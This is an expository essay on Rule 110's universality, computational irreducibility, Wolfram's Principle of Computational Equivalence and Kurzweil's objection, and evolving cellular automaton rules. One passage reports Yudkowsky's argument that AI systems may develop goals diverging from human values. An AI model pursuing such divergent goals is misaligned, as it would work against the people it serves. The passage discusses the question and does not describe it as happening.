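These sections are large even for a trivial program. According to Wolfram Science's *Initial conditions*, another note to the book, a system that only erases a single symbol needs sections of 7,204, 1,873 and 7,088 cells. A system with four blocks (000000, empty, 111111, empty) needs sections of 105,736, 34,717 and 95,404 cells.

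Much of this is padding that keeps the clock pulses from arriving too early, so the row contains less information than the cell counts suggest. A short piece of code can generate the whole row from the list of blocks and the starting word. The row's algorithmic complexity is therefore at most that of the cyclic tag program plus a constant. It can't be much lower, because one could work out the program from the row. If a chess program ran on Rule 110, everything specific to chess would be in the starting row rather than in the eight-bit rule. Kurzweil's objection to Wolfram starts from this point, that the complexity is in the software.

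A single black cell does not encode such a program, so Cook's proof does not show that the pattern grown from one cell computes anything useful. The Esolang wiki page *Rule 110* adds that nobody has proved the rule universal when the starting row has only finitely many black cells.

The endless patterns on either side each contain only as much information as one copy of the section that repeats, whereas an infinite row without repetition could contain an infinite amount. If the program is itself a universal machine, the repeating sections can stay the same for every computation, and only the finite middle has to change. Computer scientists call a system "weakly universal" when it needs such repeating patterns.

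### The cost, and what it implies about shortcuts

Cook's chain of simulations was exponentially slow because it passed through Cocke and Minsky's tag systems. Imitating a Turing machine that used 1,000 cells of tape could take more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. A tag system cannot easily detect which symbols are adjacent, so it had to represent the tape with long runs of symbols instead of a row of digits.

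Neary and Woods (2006), in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*, found a way around this. In the version that Cook describes, the system finds the next tape cell by repeatedly striking out every second remaining candidate until only the right one is left. For a tape of 1,000 cells, this takes about ten rounds. According to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), Rule 110 then needs roughly *t*³ log *t* steps to simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine. For 1,000 Turing machine steps, that is about ten billion steps of Rule 110, times some constant.

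The improvement also shows how hard Rule 110 is to predict. The class P contains the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The class NC contains the problems that a polynomial number of processors, working in parallel, can solve much faster, in time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the size. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. If any P-complete problem were in NC, every problem in P would be too, and the two classes would be the same. Most experts believe they are different.

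Neary and Woods proved that predicting *t* steps of Rule 110 is P-complete. Running the rule with one processor for each cell takes *t* rounds. If P and NC differ, no general method can reduce this to roughly the square of log₂ *t*, even with many more processors. For a million steps, that would mean a reduction from a million rounds to about 400.

In Rule 90, by contrast, the colour of any cell after *t* steps depends only on whether an odd number of certain starting cells are black. Processors working in parallel can count these cells in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 20 rounds for a million cells.

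This result is the closest anyone has come to proving that Rule 110 has what Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, meaning that no method can predict what a system will do much faster than running it. It still falls well short of a proof, because it depends on the unproved belief that P and NC differ and does not rule out smaller savings, such as a method that needs only the square root of *t* rounds. It also concerns starting rows in general, so particular rows may be easy to predict. For example, the pattern from a single black cell should be simple to predict once its collisions have left essentially one structure.

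### Other small universal systems

Conway's Game of Life is also universal, and instead of a repeating background it needs only a finite pattern on an otherwise empty grid. LifeWiki's *Universal computer* dates Conway's proof to 1982. The proof uses gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally, as signals. Their collisions perform logical operations, and blocks of live cells that can be pushed back and forth serve as memory.

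Electronic circuits can be built from a part even simpler than these automata, the NOR gate, which has two inputs and outputs 1 only when both are 0. Connecting one signal to both inputs gives NOT, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. A NOR gate followed by a NOT gives OR, and one with a NOT on each input gives AND. Networks of NOR gates can therefore compute any function of a fixed number of bits. With loops for memory and an unlimited supply of gates, they can carry out any computation. But the gate itself contributes very little, because the wiring determines what the network does.

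The search for the smallest universal Turing machine began with a question from Claude Shannon in 1956, and Minsky and Shigeru Watanabe soon competed to answer it. In *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, Neary and Woods (2011) survey the results and warn that nobody can claim to have found the smallest machine without first specifying what counts as one. The most important condition is what the tape may contain before the computation starts.

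| States × symbols | Tape outside the input |
|---|---|
| 15 × 2, 9 × 3, 6 × 4, 5 × 5 | Blank |
| 6 × 2, 3 × 3, 2 × 4 | A repeating pattern on each side |
| 2 × 3, on a two-dimensional tape | Repeating blocks, each containing the whole program |
| 2 × 3, proposed by Wolfram | An endless pattern that never repeats |

The machines in the second row are so small because they only run Rule 110, whose table is tiny. Cook notes that a program becomes much larger as it passes through this chain of translations. The two-dimensional machine is more unusual because it never writes anything. Its head moves over a fixed pattern, and its only memory is its position and its two states. This design causes a doubly exponential slowdown.

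Wolfram's own candidate has two states and three symbols. In 2007 his company awarded a prize to Alex Smith, a student in Birmingham, for a proof that the machine was universal. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt disputed the proof. Smith's construction requires an infinite starting pattern that never repeats, and the dispute is partly about whether preparing that pattern does some of the machine's computing for it. Neary and Woods also report an earlier claim, with no published proof, that no machine of this size can be universal if one entry in its table has to halt it. Wolfram's machine never halts, so that claim and Smith's could both be true.

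### What universality guarantees

A universal system can carry out every computation that any computer can, given the right starting state, enough room and enough time. Wolfram describes universality as a threshold. Beyond it, a more elaborate rule makes no new computations possible, though it may make some much faster or easier to set up.

A system is universal if it can carry out any computation when given the right starting state, whatever it does from other states. Under Rule 110, an all-white row stays white forever. A random row produces structures that collide, but nothing arranges them into a program, and Cook's construction depends on exact spacing throughout. The proof also gives no procedure for finding useful programs. To make Rule 110 translate French, someone first needs a program that translates French, which Cook's method can then convert into a starting row.

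It is also unclear how many other simple rules are universal. Among the 256 elementary rules, Cook's proof covers only Rule 110 and the three that match it when left and right, black and white, or both are swapped (Rules 124, 137 and 193). Wolfram strongly suspects that every class 4 automaton is universal, and his Principle of Computational Equivalence makes a broader claim. He expects that perhaps 27 of the elementary rules are universal. The evidence for the 27 is that some of the more complex rules, including Rule 30, can each imitate all 256 elementary rules when the starting row is suitably coded, but only for a single step. As Wolfram acknowledges, this does not establish universality in the ordinary sense. A proof like Cook's for Rule 30 would first need reliable moving structures, and the rule's disorderly pattern shows no obvious ones.

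## Wolfram's step from computation to intelligence, and Kurzweil's objection

Wolfram's guess that about 27 elementary rules are universal is one application of his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the hypothesis that almost all processes that aren't obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. He also applies it to the weather, brains and the universe. Towards the end of *A New Kind of Science*, he uses it to argue that intelligence doesn't need billions of years of evolution. Ray Kurzweil, who reviewed the book in 2002, thought that Wolfram was here confusing a machine with the programs that run on it.

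### What the principle claims

Wolfram's principle sets a limit on how sophisticated a computation can be and holds that almost every process reaches it. The limit is universal computation, which most computer scientists already accept as the Church–Turing thesis. Wolfram adds that there are in practice only two levels. A process is either simple enough to analyze, like Rule 90, or as sophisticated as any process can be. In a 2002 review of the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson splits this addition into the claims that universality is everywhere in nature and that nobody has to engineer it in. He thinks that even with these claims, the principle amounts to conventional wisdom in his field.

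Wolfram says he reached the principle after several years of running particular kinds of simple program. *What Is Ruliology?*, an essay he published in January 2026 but mostly wrote in 2021, cites as evidence the universality of Rule 110 and of his Turing machine with two states and three symbols. Pratt disputes the second result. Even if both are sound, they show only that some tiny programs are universal, whereas the principle says that nearly all programs with complicated behaviour are. A good test would be to pick such programs at random and try to prove each one universal, but these proofs are so hard that researchers have managed them only for a few carefully chosen systems.

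Another problem is that "obviously simple" has no exact definition. Rule 90 can look thoroughly disordered, and it counts as simple only because mathematicians found a shortcut. If someone found a similar shortcut for Rule 30, Wolfram could reclassify it as simple and keep the principle.

Two levels of difficulty are not enough to classify problems in general. In 1944 Emil Post, the inventor of tag systems, considered problems whose "yes" cases a program can list one by one. He asked whether every such problem is either solvable by a program or at least as hard as deciding which programs stop. In the 1950s Richard Friedberg and Albert Muchnik independently proved that some lie strictly in between. No program can solve these problems, and even a hypothetical device that solved them would not let anyone decide which programs stop.

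These intermediate problems don't refute the principle, since Wolfram claims only that *almost* all processes are equivalent. Friedberg and Muchnik built their examples step by step to rule out every possible translation, and nobody has found one that arose naturally. A defender can also point out that the procedure for listing the "yes" cases has to run every other program, so the process may be fully sophisticated even though the list it produces is not. Still, the examples show that logic alone doesn't rule out processes between simple and universal, so Wolfram needs evidence that the systems people actually meet are not intermediate.

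### From equivalence to irreducibility

Wolfram derives computational irreducibility from the principle of computational equivalence. Anything that makes predictions, whether a person or a computer, is a system that computes. The predictor could foresee another system's behaviour with much less work than that system does only if it were more sophisticated, and the principle rules that out for any system that isn't obviously simple. Wolfram concludes that nature seems complex and unpredictable because we are computationally equivalent to the systems we observe.

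But systems that can carry out the same computations can run at very different speeds. A universal program that counts to a billion before each step can still carry out every computation, yet anyone who leaves out the counting can predict what it will do about a billion times faster than it runs. The principle doesn't guarantee that natural systems are efficient.

A different argument does establish a limit on prediction, without relying on the principle. Suppose a predictor could take any program and any number *t*, and work out in far fewer than *t* steps whether the program will have printed a 1 by step *t*. Then one could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the forecast. If the forecast is "yes", the program prints nothing. If it is "no", the program prints a 1, and because the predictor is fast, it does so before step *t*. Either way the forecast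 is wrong, so no such predictor can exist.

This argument is related to Turing's proof about halting, and it is weak evidence about nature for the same reason. For each predictor, it constructs one contrived program that the predictor gets wrong. It doesn't show whether a shortcut exists for predicting the weather, or Rule 30 started from a single black cell. The result is also weaker for Rule 110, which simulates Turing machines slowly, so a predictor could still be much faster than running the rule.

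Even a system with no general shortcut can be predictable in some respects. Rule 110 is universal, but no row after the first can contain the sequence 01010. According to its table, the rule produces 010 only from the five cells 11100. To produce 01010, two such groups would have to overlap by three cells, and those three cells would have to be both 100 and 111. Without computing any cells, we therefore know that the trillionth row doesn't contain 01010.

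Looking at an automaton in less detail can also help. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld reported in 2004 that some automata in each of Wolfram's four classes, including a universal one, follow a simpler rule when we look at blocks of cells instead of single cells. Rule 146, which Wolfram puts in class 3, is an easy example to check. We group its cells in threes, call a group black only if all three cells are black, and look at every third row. Under Rule 146, three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row, five only from seven, and seven only from nine. So a group is black three steps later exactly when it and both its neighbours were black before. The groups follow Rule 128, a trivial rule under which any stretch of black groups shrinks from both ends until it is gone.

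Such a forecast leaves out most of the detail, but animals and engineers also manage without it. A bird can land on a branch without knowing the path of every air molecule. Irreducibility limits exact prediction, but a large part of intelligence is finding the features that one can predict with little computation.

### The argument about intelligence

The argument about intelligence occupies the last pages of Wolfram's book. People used to think, as Wolfram, in *Intelligence in the Universe*, tells it, that only something as complicated as a human could perform sophisticated computations, and that the whole history of life was needed to produce it. Computers weakened the first belief but not the second, because building a computer takes engineers, who are themselves products of that history. His case against both runs as follows:

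1. Intelligence is the ability to perform sophisticated computations.
2. Many systems with very simple rules perform computations as sophisticated as any.
3. Therefore intelligence doesn't require billions of years of evolution, and it should turn up all over the place.

Wolfram states the first premise conditionally, "in as much as" intelligence is associated with such computations, but he applies the conclusion broadly. He thinks people who say that the weather has a mind of its own are in effect attributing something like intelligence to a moving fluid, and he later writes that his discoveries give the old idea of animism a new basis in computation.

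Wolfram considers three things that intelligence might require beyond computation (learning and memory, adaptation, and abstraction) and finds each of them in systems nobody would call intelligent. In his view, a system learns and remembers if input leaves a lasting structure that affects its later behaviour, as when a fluid carves a channel in a solid surface. He suggests that adaptation occurs whenever a system ends up satisfying some constraint, as when a fluid flowing round an obstacle minimizes the energy it dissipates. He also argues that once we regard a system as computing, we can regard features of the computation as abstract representations of its input.

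Wolfram also guesses from this that no general definition of true intelligence exists, and that any workable one will depend on rather specific details of human intelligence. He says the same of life. He expects that people would accept something from another planet as unquestionably alive only if it shared many details with life on Earth, probably down to gelatinous materials and components like proteins and cell membranes. He adds that intelligence is hard to recognize without common ground even on Earth, since people from different cultures can have difficulty recognizing it in each other, and nobody is sure when its various aspects become active in young children.

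Wolfram's three examples work because his standard is very low. Water that has carved a channel will flow along it later, but the water hasn't got better at anything. A rat that has learned a maze reaches the food sooner, and it can then learn another maze. We can measure this difference without mentioning human anatomy or language, by counting how many kinds of problem a system learns to solve and how much experience it needs. Wolfram is right that somebody has to choose the problems and that people will tend to choose ones that matter to people, but the rat will do better than the river on nearly any varied list.

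The first premise is also ambiguous about what an ability is. Rule 110 can perform any computation in the sense that a piano can play any Chopin prelude, if someone supplies the right input. People have a stronger ability, since they perform sophisticated computations unprompted when a problem comes up. The principle is about the first kind of ability. At most, it implies that complicated processes always compute something sophisticated, not that the results solve a problem for anyone.

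Most seriously, the two conclusions use "intelligence" in different senses. If it just means sophisticated computation, it may not need a long evolution, but then a turbulent stream has it too. If it means what people normally mean, which Wolfram says depends on human details, the only known source of those details is the long biological and cultural history that he set out to dispense with. He accepts the parallel point about life, saying that simple systems may have almost any general feature of living things, but that we would probably not consider them "even close to being real examples of life". His claim that humans are "computationally no more capable than cellular automata with very simple rules" could therefore be true even if no such automaton has ever done anything intelligent in the usual sense.

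### Speed, and the difficulty of stating the problem

Brains also have to work quickly, but universality does not depend on speed. By that standard, a brain that took a century to recognize a predator would be as good as any other. Cook's original construction was exponentially slow, and it still counted as a full proof of equivalence.

Aaronson raises a related objection, that tiny universal systems need their input in an extremely complicated code. He asks whether any extremely short program solves a problem people care about, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, when the input is in a standard form. He is open to the possibility, but says Wolfram never comes close to giving an example. Without such examples, he argues, using only tiny programs just replaces a hopeless search for the right program with a hopeless search for the right way to encode the input.

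Universality is also a poor guide to how hard typical questions about a system are. Wolfram conjectured that some problems about even quite simple automata are "NP-complete". NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it, because every other problem in NP can be translated into them. His example was deciding whether any starting row of a certain kind leads to a given later row.

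Aaronson proved that for Rule 110 almost all cases of this problem are easy. A row of *n* cells has 2ⁿ possible starts and as many possible outcomes, and each start leads to one outcome, so on average exactly one start leads to a given outcome in *t* steps. A computer can usually trace the few candidates backwards and check them. Aaronson also explained that the obvious proof that the worst cases are hard didn't work at the time, because it needed a fast way of running Turing machines on Rule 110, which Neary and Woods found only in 2006. A problem about a universal rule can therefore be very hard in the worst case even if almost all cases are easy.

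Wolfram himself has returned to questions of speed. In *Business Innovation Managing Life QA December 17 2025 Transcript* (2025), he mentions that he is working on a project about whether P equals NP, a famous open question in computer science. If P equals NP, every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The principle doesn't bear directly on this question, since it treats fast and slow computations as equally sophisticated.

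His book already contained a method for such questions. It examines every small program, rather than trying to prove that no program of any size solves a problem quickly. A Turing machine with four states and two symbols has a table of eight entries. Each entry specifies one of two symbols, one of two directions and one of four next states. That gives 16 options per entry, so there are 16⁸ such machines, or about 4.3 billion. Wolfram found one that takes exponentially long to solve a certain problem, though no other machine of its size solves it faster. He conjectured that no larger machine can do substantially better.

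Aaronson doubted that the method could reach even five-state machines, of which there are 20¹⁰, or about ten trillion. Nobody then knew the maximum number of steps a five-state machine can run on a blank tape before it stops, though the best candidate ran for 47,176,870. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that this is the maximum, so the survey of small machines has gone further than he expected. But his main objection stands. The number of machines grows exponentially with the number of states, and deciding what each one does is again Turing's unsolvable problem. Even a complete survey of small machines would not settle P versus NP, which concerns programs of every length.

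### Kurzweil's review

In *Reflections on Stephen Wolfram's A New Kind of Science* (2002), Kurzweil agrees with Wolfram that very simple rules can produce surprisingly intricate patterns, and he does not dispute the proof that Rule 110 is universal. His objection has five steps.

Kurzweil first objects that a class 4 automaton keeps producing the same sort of streaks and triangles, however long it runs. The patterns "do not evolve into, say, insects or humans, or Chopin preludes". Wolfram had found that adding more colours or dimensions doesn't lead to more complex behaviour, and presented this as a sign that simple rules are enough. Kurzweil argues that if neither longer runs nor richer rules increase the complexity, then there is a limit to what cellular automata can produce.

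Kurzweil next addresses universality, arguing that a universal computer solves no interesting problem until someone gives it software, and that the complexity of that software is what needs explaining. In his view, Wolfram is comparing two systems' hardware when he calls them computationally equivalent.

Kurzweil thinks the missing element is selection. In a genetic algorithm, a computer starts with random candidate solutions to a problem, keeps the better ones, combines and mutates them, and repeats this for thousands of generations. Engineers have obtained good designs this way that nobody wrote by hand. But he adds that these algorithms also level off, so running them longer doesn't help, and that none has produced anything like the breadth of human intelligence. He concludes that evolution would have to act on its own rules, including how the genetic code represents a solution, and take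 place in a complex environment.

The review gets two details wrong. One is Kurzweil's claim that the 256 elementary rules reduce to 64 if you ignore differences of left and right or black and white. He seems to have divided by four, which would be correct if every rule had four distinct versions, as Rule 110 does. But Rule 90 is its own mirror image and has only two. The correct count is the average number of rules that each of the four symmetries leaves unchanged. Doing nothing leaves all 256 unchanged, swapping left and right leaves 64, swapping the colours leaves 16, and doing both leaves 16, so the answer is (256 + 64 + 16 + 16) ÷ 4 = 88.

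He also describes class 4 behaviour as largely random-looking, which fits class 3 better. The two mistakes don't damage his case, because neither Rule 30's texture nor Rule 110's structures develop into anything like insects.

The first step of Kurzweil's argument is plausible for the patterns people have looked at, but it depends on what "level" means. If complexity is measured by the length of the shortest description, he is nearly right. Logical depth, however, may keep rising, even though nobody would see it in the picture. The claim is false for Rule 110 in general, because with a suitable starting row the rule can run any program, including a simulation of evolution.

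Kurzweil's second step is the strongest, and the details of Cook's proof support it, because everything specific to a task goes into the starting row. But it doesn't follow that the software has to be long. A genetic algorithm is a short program. If it runs in a simple simulated world and gets its "random" numbers from a formula, whatever it breeds also has a short description, for the same reason that a row of Rule 30 does. So Kurzweil's remedy is another simple program, and Rule 110 could run it. He and Wolfram disagree less about whether a simple start can lead to a mind than about whether any complicated-looking process is enough. The complex environment Kurzweil adds at the end could change this, since a real environment can supply information that the program lacks.

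His fourth and fifth steps are claims about what happens when people run such systems, but he gives no measurements for them. Part of the levelling off occurs because a genetic algorithm improves its candidates only against the score it has been given, so once they reach the best possible score, selection can't improve them further.

### Wolfram's reply

In an April 2005 interview, Andres Hax of the Argentine newspaper *Clarín* asked Wolfram whether Kurzweil's remark about insects and Chopin damaged the principle. Wolfram (2005), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, replied that class 4 automata can make surprisingly good music. He said that developing an intuition for these systems takes many experiments, and that whenever he thinks they can't do something, he turns out to be wrong. He expected that over the next few decades, technology with very simple underlying rules would do remarkably sophisticated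 things, and the principle would come to seem almost obvious.

Wolfram's reply is a fair answer to anyone who says that a cellular automaton will never do some particular thing, because such predictions often rest only on a failure of imagination. But it doesn't address the distinction between hardware and software. A grid of cells becomes music only after somebody decides which cells stand for which notes, listens to the results and keeps the good ones. Those choices depend on a musician's taste, which is a kind of selection, and Wolfram doesn't mention selection in his reply.

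Wolfram comes closer to the point when he describes his own work. He has long searched large numbers of simple programs for useful ones, which he calls mining the computational universe. In Edge's *Mining the Computational Universe*, he says that the search turns up small rules that do very sophisticated things a person can hardly understand, and that the challenge is to connect them with what humans care about. To find a useful program, he says, "you've got to define what you want". This concedes a good deal to Kurzweil, because it means that sophisticated computation is plentiful but a standard for telling the useful programs from the rest is scarce.

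*What Is Ruliology?* keeps the two apart in the same way. Wolfram uses "ruliology" for the basic science of what simple rules do, and he separates it from computer science, which he says is about programs that people build for particular purposes. A typical result is that when Rule 73 starts from one black cell, black cells appear only in blocks of odd length. Wolfram still calls the principle crucial for guiding intuition in this work, though he says everyday practice doesn't require engaging with all of it. He presents the search for useful programs as an application of these results, much as displays were an application of earlier research into liquid crystals.

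### Whether pursuing goals is something more

If sophisticated computation is everywhere but useful computation is rare, perhaps pursuing goals sets a mind apart. Wolfram tends to attribute the goals to people. In Edge's *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, he says AI systems can execute goals, and asks how we should tell them what to do. He says ordinary language works well for asking a phone a short question, but badly for anything long and complicated.

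In November 2024 Wolfram discussed the risk from AI for more than four hours with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who argues that advanced AI threatens to wipe out humanity. According to the programme notes to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Yudkowsky argued that the danger comes mainly from the difficulty of giving AI systems the right aims, and from goals that emerge on their own and diverge from human values. Wolfram acknowledged some risk but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky fears. MIRI (2025) notes that Yudkowsky objects to the phrase "AI risk", arguing that nobody would speak of "asteroid risk" if an asteroid were heading straight for Earth.

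*Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024), a post on the blog New Savanna, reports that Wolfram also said he has long been used to dealing with computers smarter than he is, and that he regards the universe as smarter than him too. These views follow naturally from his account of intelligence. If the weather's computations are already as sophisticated as ours, people have always lived among systems they couldn't predict, and a machine smarter than we are is nothing fundamentally new.

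But a storm and a capable opponent are unpredictable in different ways. A beginner playing a strong chess program can't predict its moves, but can predict that he will lose. If he finds a better defence, the program will change its moves and still win. A storm doesn't adjust its course to get past a wall that someone has built. A rough test of whether a system pursues a goal is therefore whether it reaches the same outcome by a different route when the obstacles change.

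By this test, pursuing a goal is still computing, so it does not contradict the principle. It is also a matter of degree, as Wolfram's example of the fluid suggests. Water running downhill gets round a rock but stays behind a dam, even if a short climb would let it flow much further down. A thermostat keeps a room warm in mild and cold weather but does nothing about an open window. An animal gets round far more kinds of obstacles, including some that neither it nor its ancestors ever met.

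The principle treats all of these systems as equals once they are universal, so we can't use it to predict which will pursue goals or how well. This weakens Wolfram's reassurance, because the weather doesn't show us how a machine built to win will behave. It also weakens Yudkowsky's alarm, because great computing power doesn't by itself imply that a machine is trying to achieve anything. Whether it is depends on the particular program and how that program came about. Chess programs pursue wins because their makers wrote that aim into them or trained them by rewarding it, and no one has done either for Rule 110.

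## What natural selection adds to simple rules

Animals pursue goals although nobody built them to, because those that were bad at staying alive left fewer offspring. Kurzweil wanted selection added to Wolfram's account, but Wolfram had already considered it and concluded that it contributes little to the complexity of living things and often reduces it. In 2024 he partly changed his mind, after selection worked far better in one of his own experiments than he had expected.

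### The argument of 2002

In *Fundamental Issues in Biology*, a section of *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram treats an organism's genetic material as a program for building it. He supposes that the human program contains millions of separate rules, making it comparable to a large piece of software. He grants that an organism with many different organs probably needs many sets of rules, but he suspects that the most obvious complexity in living things, such as their textures and pigmentation patterns, needs neither a long program nor natural selection. Many simple rules produce complex behaviour, so one picked nearly at random will often be enough.

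One of Wolfram's arguments is that selection has difficulty improving a complex feature, because it has to find a change in the program that alters the feature in the right direction. It is hard to predict what a program will do, and harder still to find a program that produces a desired behaviour. While writing the book, Wolfram wanted programs with particular kinds of complex behaviour, and he worked hard on searches that would improve a program step by step, using tricks from biology and elsewhere. He reports that these searches never succeeded, and that he always went back to trying all the programs or picking them at random.

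Wolfram concludes that natural selection can successfully adjust only fairly simple features. He thinks this is a large part of why organisms consist of separate organs, each with some simple attributes that selection can change in a meaningful way. In his view, selection therefore pushes organisms away from complexity and towards the predictable designs that engineers favour.

His other argument compares closely related species, which often differ dramatically in pigmentation but hardly at all in other features. Wolfram thinks selection shaped the constant features, while random changes in the genetic program produced the variable ones. The variable features also look the most complex, so he thinks that much of the obvious complexity in organisms arises "not because of natural selection, but rather in spite of it".

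The comparison between species is weak evidence. Selection keeps a feature constant when the same version works best everywhere, but it can drive related species apart when they live in different surroundings. Selection also caused a rapid change in pigmentation in peppered moths. Dark moths spread through the sooty woods of industrial England in the nineteenth century because birds overlooked them on blackened trees, and they became rare again once the air was cleaner. But being dark all over is a simple feature, so the moths fit Wolfram's narrower claim that selection works best on simple things.

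Few biologists seem to have agreed with Wolfram. In his notes to the section, he says that most of those he talked to could quickly name features that selection had not shaped, but when he asked them about complexity, the vast majority still ended up explaining it by selection.

### Why leopards have spots and polar bears do not

According to Shalizi, Wolfram shows no understanding of evolution. He writes that a cellular automaton that produces spots can give a rough idea of how a leopard might get its spots, but can't establish that leopards get them that way. He adds that anyone who thinks the model has explained the spots will never ask why polar bears have none.

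The first complaint is about mechanism. In 1952 Turing proposed that two substances spreading through living tissue could form patterns. One stimulates the production of both, and the other suppresses the first. If the suppressor spreads faster, a small chance excess of the first substance grows into a peak and prevents other peaks from forming nearby, so spots or stripes appear at regular intervals. A cellular automaton can imitate this if nearby coloured cells make a cell more likely to become coloured and more distant ones make it less likely.

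In a review he wrote in 2002, Shalizi said that nobody had identified even one pair of such substances in decades of searching. He thought the mechanisms biologists were finding looked complicated and inelegant, though reliable. In the fruit fly embryo, for example, a gene called *even-skipped* becomes active in seven evenly spaced stripes. Separate stretches of DNA control individual stripes or pairs of stripes, and each stretch responds to its own combination of proteins, although the pattern looks like the work of one repeating process.

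In March 2012 Shalizi added an update about a paper in *Nature Genetics* by Andrew Economou and colleagues. It described what he called a fairly convincing example of a Turing mechanism, which lays down the stripes that become the ridges on the roof of a mammal's mouth. So a simple local rule does produce at least one real biological pattern. This removes Shalizi's strongest evidence against such models, but it also supports his point about method, because the evidence came from work on the tissue and not from a picture that looked right.

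His question about polar bears would remain even if biologists knew exactly how every coat pattern forms, because it concerns adaptation rather than intricacy. A feature is intricate if it has a lot of detail, and it is an adaptation if it exists because it helped an animal's ancestors survive and reproduce. A snowflake is intricate but not an adaptation. A polar bear's plain white coat is an adaptation that hides the bear on the ice, and an eye is both intricate and an adaptation. One simple mechanism might produce spots, stripes or a plain coat depending on a few chemical rates, and selection could then determine which of them a species keeps.

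Wolfram's 2002 argument is mostly about intricacy, and it may well be right about many shells and animal coats. It applies much less to intelligence, which needs explaining mainly because of what it allows an animal to do.

### Evolving a rule one change at a time

In February 2024, encouraged by the success of machine learning, Wolfram tried a step-by-step search again, and his three-line program worked. His May 2024 essay for the Wolfram Institute, *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, describes the method and results, and he later published a version in the journal *Complex Systems* (Wolfram, 2025).

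Biologists call an organism's genetic make-up its genotype, and the body and behaviour that develop from it its phenotype. In Wolfram's model the genotype is the rule of a cellular automaton with three colours, say white, red and blue. The phenotype is the pattern that the rule grows from one red cell. A cell and its two neighbours can have 27 combinations of colours. Wolfram fixes one outcome, so that three white cells always give white and empty space stays empty. The other 26 outcomes are free, which makes 3²⁶, or about 2.5 × 10¹², possible rules. The search goes as follows:

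1. Start with the rule that turns every combination white, under which the red cell vanishes at once.
2. Pick one of the 26 outcomes at random and change it to one of the other two colours. There are 52 possible changes.
3. Run the new rule from one red cell and count the steps until every cell is white. This is the pattern's lifetime.
4. Keep the change if the lifetime is finite and no shorter than before. Otherwise undo it.
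5. Go back to step 2.

A pattern that never dies counts as a failure, which Wolfram compares to a tumour.

One can work out the first few changes by hand. Write W, R and B for the colours. Under the starting rule, the only combinations with any effect are the three that contain the red cell: WWR, WRW and RWW. So 46 of the 52 possible changes do nothing yet. Three of the others turn the red cell into another single red cell, in the same place or next to it, and this then repeats forever. The last three turn it into a single blue cell, which dies at the next step. One way to continue from there is:

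| Change to the rule | Rows of the pattern | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| None | R | 1 |
| WRW now gives B | R, B | 2 |
| WWR now gives B | R, BB | 2 |
| WBB now gives B | R, BB, B | 3 |

The change to WWR doesn't lengthen the pattern's lifetime, but without it two blue cells would never appear side by side, and the change to WBB would have no effect. Neutral changes like this are essential. When Wolfram accepted only changes that lengthened the lifetime, the search stopped after a single improvement.

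With neutral changes allowed, different runs produced elaborate patterns that lasted 51, 107, 162 and 723 steps. The Wolfram Institute essay also reports longer-lived patterns found by other methods. A search of all 129 million rules that treat left and right alike found one that lasted 2,194 steps, and a directed form of random sampling found one that lasted 10,863. This last pattern alternates between regular and disorderly stretches, with no visible sign that it will end.

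Such cases make the fitness function awkward to apply. No general procedure can tell whether a pattern will eventually die, so the search has to stop each run at some point and treat any surviving pattern as infinite. It will therefore reject some rules whose patterns have very long but finite lifetimes.

### Plateaus and dead ends

The lifetime stays the same for long periods and then jumps, often because of a single change. Wolfram compares this to "punctuated equilibrium", the long periods of little change and short bursts of rapid change that many palaeontologists see in the fossil record. In one example with two colours, he worked out that the shortest route to the final pattern took nine changes. The random search had made 169, many of which cancelled each other out. The Wolfram Institute's *Institute Output* lists a follow-up by Willem Nielsen on how such bursts depend on the length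 of the genome and the number of workable solutions.

During a plateau, a rule can keep changing without any change in its fitness. One of the evolved rules uses only 18 of its 26 outcomes to grow its pattern. The other eight can each take any of three values, so 3⁸ = 6,561 different rules produce the same pattern, and the search can drift among them. Each of these rules has only 36 single changes that affect an outcome in use, but the whole set has 6,561 × 36 = 236,196 rules one such change away. Many of those behave differently from each other because the altered pattern starts using outcomes that were idle before.

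Wolfram argues that the search succeeds because rules can change in many directions and computational irreducibility makes the results effectively random, so at least one change is probably an improvement. Randomness alone would not be enough. If the lifetimes of neighbouring rules were unrelated, a rule that outlived 99% of all rules would have a 59% chance (0.99⁵²) that none of its 52 neighbours lived longer. For a rule that outlived 99.9%, the chance would be 95%, so a search would soon stall. Wolfram found much the same when he assigned random scores to the points of a two-dimensional grid, and he agrees that the scores also need some regularity. The search therefore depends on similar rules behaving somewhat similarly, and on the long detours that neutral changes make possible.

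He also says the three-colour runs don't seem to get stuck. The evidence from smaller families of rules is less encouraging. *Foundations of Biological Evolution*, Wolfram's follow-up from later in 2024, maps every route a search could take through the two-colour rules in which each cell depends on five cells. There are about two billion of these rules. The search can't make progress from the rule that turns everything white, because any change that affects the black cell produces another single black cell at every step, forever. Wolfram therefore started from a rule that already had two outcomes set to black.

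From there the search can reach 2,407 patterns, but 984 of them are dead ends, and some of these are very short-lived. The longest-lived pattern in the family lasts 308 steps, and a random series of changes has about a one in 14,000 chance of ending there. Selection of this kind can find good solutions, but it is unlikely to find the best one.

### What the fitness function puts in

Wolfram's fitness function rewards patterns that live as long as possible and then die. It does not specify their shape, so the elaborate shapes must come from the way the rules behave. An exhaustive search of the two billion rules with two colours found every pattern that lives longer than 100 steps. Wolfram describes these patterns as ornate and concludes that a long finite life requires such complexity, however evolution reaches it.

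But this may only be true because the rules are so short. Suppose an automaton had 51 colours, and a lone cell went from colour 1 to colour 2 and so on up to colour 50, then turned white. Its pattern would be a single column that lasted exactly 50 steps. With three colours the same trick gives a lifetime of only two steps, so a longer life requires something less obvious. Genomes are far longer than these rules and have room for simple mechanisms. Forms that are unavoidable in a tiny program may therefore be avoidable in an animal.

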